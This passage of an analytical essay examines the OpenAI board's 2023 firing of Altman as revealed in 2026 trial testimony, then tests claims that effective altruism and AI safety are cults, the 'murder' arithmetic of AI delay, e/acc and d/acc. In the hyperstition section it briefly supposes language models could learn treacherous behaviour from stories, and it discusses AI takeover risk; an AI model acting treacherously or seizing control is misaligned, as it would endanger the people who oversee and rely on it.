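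Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, he also admitted that he had not checked the memo's stories with the people it named as witnesses or sources. He said that it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the board's process rushed and blamed inexperience. These admissions make the memo weaker evidence that Altman lied on any given occasion. It is still good evidence of why the directors acted, since that depends on what they believed at the time.

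The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk owned a competitor and stood to gain from anything that hurt OpenAI, and his lawyers called witnesses accordingly. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati, who said Altman had told different people opposite things. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she also said he was deceptive at times. Field quotes her saying her concerns were "completely management related", and describes a September 2022 document in which she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities. Murati now runs a rival company, but she also campaigned for Altman's return and thought the board had handled the firing badly, so it is hard to see her as partisan to either side.

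Toner and McCauley had their own reputations to defend. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Fortune (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board, and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Zilis supported them on one point, testifying that the whole board had been extremely concerned when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Toner had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter.

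Sutskever appeared in person on May 11. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling the firing "amateur city" and saying he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor.

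The jury never ruled on any of this. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that jurors took less than two hours on May 18 to find that Musk had sued too late. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's shift toward profit anyway.

### The evidence that favors the accelerationists

The most awkward testimony for EA's defenders concerns a meeting after the board fired Altman. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with the company's mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it even more bluntly than that. Murati texted Altman that weekend that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

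Toner's remark is defensible as a reading of OpenAI's charter, which says the organization's primary duty is to humanity. A nonprofit director is supposed to be able to imagine the mission continuing without the company. Sutskever thought she was definitely wrong that week, but he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Still, accelerationists had said people like her would let OpenAI be destroyed for a principle, and Toner apparently said she could accept that. Accepting that outcome once the crisis had begun is different from firing Altman to cause it, and nothing in the testimony indicates that she wanted it beforehand.

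Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he himself was "very unhappy" about the idea. Eddy, whose client would benefit if the firing looked like a rival's plot, also had him confirm that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

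A merger would have left one fewer company in the AI race, which might well appeal to someone who fears that race. But Anthropic builds the same kind of system as OpenAI, and the two sides discussed the merger "extremely briefly" because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. People who had planned the firing as a takeover would presumably have dealt with those obstacles first.

Toner may also have moved against Altman to protect her own board seat, a motive that has nothing to do with philosophy. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it.

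Shear had said publicly that he favored slowing AI development, so the board's choice of him fits the EA explanation. But the board had first picked Murati, whose job was to build and ship OpenAI's products, and when Shear took over he said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

### How safety entered the decision

Toner's statement that the firing wasn't about AI safety is slightly oversimplified, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contested changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Sutskever's memo included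 a similar dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had heard about it secondhand, but Murati testified that she had checked with the company lawyer involved, Jason Kwon, and that Kwon's account did not match Altman's.

A director who regards such reviews as paperwork might let these things pass, but one who thinks AI could become catastrophically dangerous would consider a chief executive who misreports safety reviews unfit for the job, even if no product had yet hurt anyone. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and 97.9 WEVE reported that such goals included creating safe artificial general intelligence.

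Other complaints had little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati's complaints were mostly about the difficulty of doing her job.

The mixed explanation therefore fits the documents best. Several directors cared about AI risk, and this probably made them less willing to forgive what they saw as dishonesty. For Toner and McCauley, EA may have been one source of that concern. But the testimony contains no sign that an EA organization or donor directed the vote, and the memo that prompted it mainly listed complaints about Altman as a manager. The accelerationists were right that the beliefs of a few directors mattered a great deal, but they were wrong about who started the push for the vote and probably about the reasons for it.

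### Verdon's remark about the board

In the Fridman interview, published on December 29, 2023, Verdon said effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". On that date the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, none of whom was a known effective altruist. Toner and McCauley had left more than a month earlier.

The two men recorded the conversation earlier, but the claim was wrong even then. Verdon refers to the near-collapse of OpenAI as "a couple of weeks ago" and to his company's launch, which followed the Forbes article of December 1, as "last week". The recording therefore dates from December, after the new board had taken over.

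Verdon's claim would have been closer to the truth in November 2023. Before the firing, directors with clear EA ties held two of the board's six seats. For about five days after Altman and Brockman left the board, those directors held two of four, enough to block a decision but not to make one. Earlier in the same interview, Verdon said that "a couple board members" had enough power to potentially collapse the company, which is much more accurate.

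## Whether "cult" and "death cult" are accurate

Calling the movement a cult is a claim about what it does to its own members, whereas the OpenAI case concerned how people with EA ties used their power over a company. The evidence therefore has to come from people who know the movement from the inside. Much of what they have described happened in the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA and AI safety but is distinct from both.

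### A test for cults

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied Chinese "thought reform" in the 1950s and later applied his findings to cults. In a 1991 article he identified cults by three characteristics: a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by the leader and an inner circle. The coercive methods he listed include controlling all communication within the group, pressing members to confess, claiming scientific authority for the group's doctrine, and teaching members to trust that doctrine over their own experience.

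Lifton's criteria mostly concern how a group behaves, and fear of the end of the world is not one of them. Lifton himself took the threat of nuclear war seriously and thought that cults exploited the fear of it. Andreessen, by contrast, compares the beliefs of "AI risk doomers" with those of millenarian sects.

Many scholars reject this approach. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, argues that it is circular: critics call a group a cult because it brainwashes people, but they infer the brainwashing from the group's strange beliefs, which they assume nobody would otherwise hold. He says that most scholars of new religions have abandoned the brainwashing theory, and he prefers to ask whether a group commits real crimes. According to Psychiatric Times, most sociologists say that people join unorthodox groups because of their own views of those groups, while many clinicians favor thought reform as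 the explanation.

Introvigne's objection matters here because the idea that AI might kill everyone sounds bizarre to many people. But it is weaker against criteria an outsider can check, such as whether members can talk to critics and whether they can afford to leave.

### Leaders

EA has several prominent figures but no single leader. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, became Sam Bankman-Fried's moral adviser. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of spreading the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. If they did, they badly misled people about a major donor. But Brennan writes in the Asterisk essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that EA members universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud once it came out, which is not how people usually treat a leader they worship.

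AI safety has a stronger candidate in Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose series of essays on clear thinking, the Sequences, drew the rationalist community together. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) calls everyone else in the field "in effect, a smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's core group. That claim is almost impossible to refute, because any researcher with no connection to Yudkowsky can be counted as part of the smokescreen.

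A better source is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a second Asterisk article, for which Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups in or near the community. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and has stayed out of community-building. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included exes and former clients, so this is a sympathetic source, though the same article is scathing about other leaders. But several interviewees thought the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, because the essays seem to offer readers a way to solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future.

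### Control over members

Someone can be an effective altruist by giving to a malaria charity and never meet another member. These communities are more insular near the center, where people may share houses, employers and partners. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* looks at group houses, polyamory and leaders' privileges, and concludes that EA is a cult.

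Some of the community's customs are openly religious in form. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a Secular Solstice ceremony held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, with nearly 500 people and a 28-person choir. The chandeliers dimmed one by one, and the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the room, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold has described his role as "village priest". Ordinary churches also have choirs and priests, so these features are not evidence that the community coerces its members.

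Leverage Research, an independent research organization with rationalist ties, fits Lifton's description much better. According to Brennan, its staff developed a grand theory of psychology called Connection Theory. They diagrammed one another's mental processes and practiced "belief reporting", which meant setting a firm intention to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Some debugging sessions, in which a trainer worked through a colleague's problems, lasted six hours or more.

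Leverage researchers lived together, and the organization provided meals, transportation and help during mental health crises. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not restrain the others. Some researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many came to take the occult seriously. The organization finally split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

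This matches several of Lifton's methods, including confession, a claim to scientific authority and control of communication. It does not match his picture of a leader exploiting followers, because former members told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer and that trainers suffered too. Experiences also varied, and a group that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal. Brennan found that rationalist groups generally did better with a practical task than when they spent their days analyzing each other.

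### Dissent and the cost of leaving

Neither EA nor AI safety enforces a single doctrine. Some of their members help build frontier AI at Anthropic while others want governments to stop that work, and they argue about it in public. Effective altruists do tend to defer to more experienced members. Brennan says this deference leads to poorly thought-out views about charities, and many in the movement have criticized it.

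Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, came to see the ideology as deeply harmful and has attacked it for years. Torres has received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns the threats but attributes them to the internet at large, noting that no major or minor thinker in these movements supports harassment. That may be right, but people thinking about leaving may still fear the same treatment.

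For professionals, the main risk of leaving is probably financial. When one funder supplies most of a field's charitable money, a researcher who breaks with its assumptions may reasonably worry about the next grant. Academics in other small fields have the same worry. People at Leverage risked far more by leaving, because they could lose their home, job, therapist and friends at once, and some who left felt helpless in the outside world.

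### Exploitation

The most serious evidence on this point is *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), a Time investigation in which seven women connected to the movement described harassment, coercion and sexual assault within it. Their accounts are enough to show a problem that EA organizations had a duty to address, but not how common abuse is in a movement of thousands or whether it is more common there than elsewhere. Lifton's criterion also requires that the exploitation be by the leadership.

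Torres also cites luxury spending. Effective Ventures, the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought a manor in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book while telling television viewers that he gave away half his income. Critics can fairly accuse a movement built on thrift of hypocrisy for this. But donors who dislike how a charity spends money can stop giving, while cult members can seldom refuse their leaders so easily.

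By Lifton's criteria, "cult" is a poor description of EA or AI safety as a whole, but a reasonable one for parts of Leverage. Another group, whose alleged crimes are much worse, is the hardest case for defenders of the wider community.

### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom authorities describe as their leader. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) reports that members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, and that the group is linked to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an alleged attack on a California landlord, who was later killed. A couple were shot dead at their Pennsylvania home. A border agent and another member died in a highway shootout in Vermont.

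The courts have settled little of this. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported on defendants in three states. In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, which she had earlier denied. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in Vermont and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer said in July that he had waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence and received little, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will defend herself in the federal gun case. Her lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult.

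Brennan attributes the alleged violence to the group's ideas, particularly an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) under which members should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the group's internal dynamics is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

The Zizians emerged from the rationalist community but tended to cut off their old friends there. The dead were a landlord, one member's parents, a border agent and two of the group's own members, and none of the reported charges concerns an attempt to slow AI. The case is therefore very weak evidence about the people who write AI policy or test models.

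Brennan does, however, know of perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and most interviewees insisted that the beliefs did the damage. Some people who expected AI to cause human extinction found it hard to care about anything else. Those without the skills to contribute attached themselves to any project that might help, and some ended up in an abusive group. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. The cases illustrate how belief in an AI catastrophe may help make a group destructive, but nobody seems to have compared the rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

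### Torres's argument and the replies

Torres's deeper objection is to the philosophy. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of Silicon Valley beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism, EA and longtermism. Torres has described these beliefs as a secular religion that promises heaven in this world, and asks what believers would refuse to do to protect trillions of future lives. The obvious example is Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill had urged to earn as much as possible in order to give it away. Torres argues that this way of thinking excuses harmful work.

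Brennan replies that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant hypotheticals, and 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organization, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Large EA funders also divide their money between people alive now and future generations. Brennan concedes that danger arises because rationalists and effective altruists, unlike most ethicists, act on some of their conclusions. Most stop short of the extreme ones, but Brennan admits that they struggle to explain where they stop. This weakens the defense, because a movement that relies on its members' good sense will sometimes recruit people who lack it.

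In his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward cultishness unless its members constantly work to prevent it, because the drift comes from ordinary human nature. On this view, cultish behavior among a cause's supporters is not evidence that the cause is wrong. Yudkowsky saw the danger early, but that doesn't mean the community avoided it, and at Leverage it plainly did not.

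Torres is an awkward ally for accelerationists. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for an end to economic growth. Torres also criticizes e/acc. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places e/acc and EA about an inch apart on an imaginary five-foot-wide map of ideologies, because their supporters want much the same future.

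### Does anyone want people to die?

As a claim about motives, "death cult" is backwards, because AI safety's stated purpose is to prevent human extinction. People who wanted extinction would presumably celebrate the prospect, but the crowd at the Berkeley solstice was grieving.

The best evidence for the "death cult" label is Yudkowsky's support for an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that defy it by developing AI, even nuclear powers. He would accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid what he considers near-certain extinction. Brennan compares this to the calculations that governments have made since 1945. Even if Yudkowsky's judgment is terrible, he is proposing to accept one risk of mass death to avoid another, and he doesn't want either outcome.

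### Would delay cost lives?

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder" is about consequences. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

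| Length of delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to delay | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percent | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 1 year | 100 percent | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 10 years | 10 percent | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 10 years | 50 percent | 300 million | 3.75 points |
| 10 years | 100 percent | 600 million | 7.5 points |

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5 percent risk. The question also covered disasters that people might survive, but suppose the whole 5 percent is a risk of extinction. In the first row, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it removed as little as one sixty-seventh of the danger. In the last row, a ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely.

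A delay saves only the lives that correspond to the risk it removes, so multiplying 5 percent by 8 billion to get 400 million expected deaths doesn't settle the matter. A delay might remove a lot of the risk if laboratories used the time to learn how to control their systems, but it might remove none, or make things worse, if they merely waited or a less careful competitor took the lead. I would put more weight on the assumption about how much risk a delay removes than on any other, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

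Counting lives equally also favors Andreessen's argument somewhat. Many of the people who die each year are old, and an ordinary medical advance would give them fewer extra years than an average person would lose in a catastrophe. If AI cured aging, that difference would mostly disappear. Counting future generations strongly favors delay. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped longtermism, granted in 2003 that delaying technology sacrifices enormous value, but calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The table counts only people alive today, so a reader can reject longtermism and still favor a short delay.

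Andreessen's accusation of murder follows only if the risk from AI is close to zero or delay does nothing to reduce it. His conclusion is consistent with his belief that the risk is negligible, but the word "murder" doesn't support that belief. Someone who thinks the risk is high could use the same arithmetic to accuse accelerationists of causing deaths.

### Testing the hyperstition argument

Whether pessimism makes bad futures more likely, as Verdon claims, also depends on how people respond to it. Fear of a catastrophe makes it less likely if people take precautions, and more likely if they despair or become reckless. Some of Brennan's interviewees described people paralyzed by the stakes. But Mike Blume, who was depressed and unemployed when he joined a rationalist group house, said that believing the future depended on him got him out of bed to learn programming.

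Fear of AI might increase the danger in two ways. People who feared that someone else would build AI carelessly helped found leading AI companies, which probably intensified the race. Language models also learn from human writing, so stories about treacherous machines might conceivably teach them to behave that way. Neither possibility supports Verdon's argument much. In the first, the problem with fear is that it speeds up AI development, and developers could address the second by changing the training data.

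### Fanatics and hoaxers

Calling AI safety a cult implies that its members believe their warnings, which is hard to reconcile with calling those warnings a hoax. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Elon Musk called the episode a psy-op, and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". But Duncan reports that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and he estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than one in ten.

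A critic can combine the two accusations by saying that cynical leaders exploit sincere followers, much as Andreessen's bootleggers profit from his Baptists. This is coherent and may be true of some executives, but it requires evidence about particular leaders. Coxon gave up equity, which is good evidence that he, at least, was not one of the cynics. His sincerity doesn't make his forecast correct, since sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times.

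### The accusation turned on e/acc

Accelerationists have also been called a cult. In October 2023, The Information ran a profile of e/acc with the words "It's a Cult" in the headline. Mike Solana of Pirate Wires replied in December that e/acc was only a funny, technologically progressive meme, and added that EA increasingly did look like a cult. By Lifton's criteria, he was right that e/acc was not a cult, because a person who adds "e/acc" to a social media profile can remove it the next day and lose very little.

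A more substantial criticism concerns Verdon's view of humanity's successors. An early e/acc manifesto declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and argues that intelligence must move to other materials to spread through space. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg called some of these ideas "deeply unsettling". Language Log's *Effective X* quotes a Business Insider article that placed the movement on a "razor's edge" between techno-libertarian philosophy and nihilism. Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon largely agreed about where Verdon's plan would lead, but disagreed about whether that would be terrible.

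Verdon's defenders say this misreads him. They argue that he wants more consciousness in the universe, that killing humanity would destroy much of it, and that competitive markets will favor AI that benefits people. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, they would rather conscious machines survived than nothing. They also point out that many rationalists would happily upload their own minds to computers.

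That is a reasonable defense against the charge that Verdon wants people dead. It leaves a practical worry, because he trusts markets to protect humans, while AI safety researchers want tested methods for doing so. Even critics at the time thought only a minority of people who used the e/acc label, perhaps 15 percent, shared his indifference to whether the future is human.

### Buterin's middle position

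Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to find common ground in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called his position "d/acc", with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive" but also for decentralization and democracy. He agreed with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he considered AI different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth, and he put the risk of catastrophe at around 10 percent.

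He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, secure software and better ways of checking information. This would limit the harm a dangerous AI could do without giving a government or a few companies control over everyone else, the outcome Verdon fears most. The program is appealing, and people on both sides could start working on much of it now.

It does not say what to do if dangerous AI arrives before the defenses do. Buterin addressed that problem in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He preferred to start with legal liability, but suggested that if this proved too weak, governments should have the means to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 percent for a year or two.
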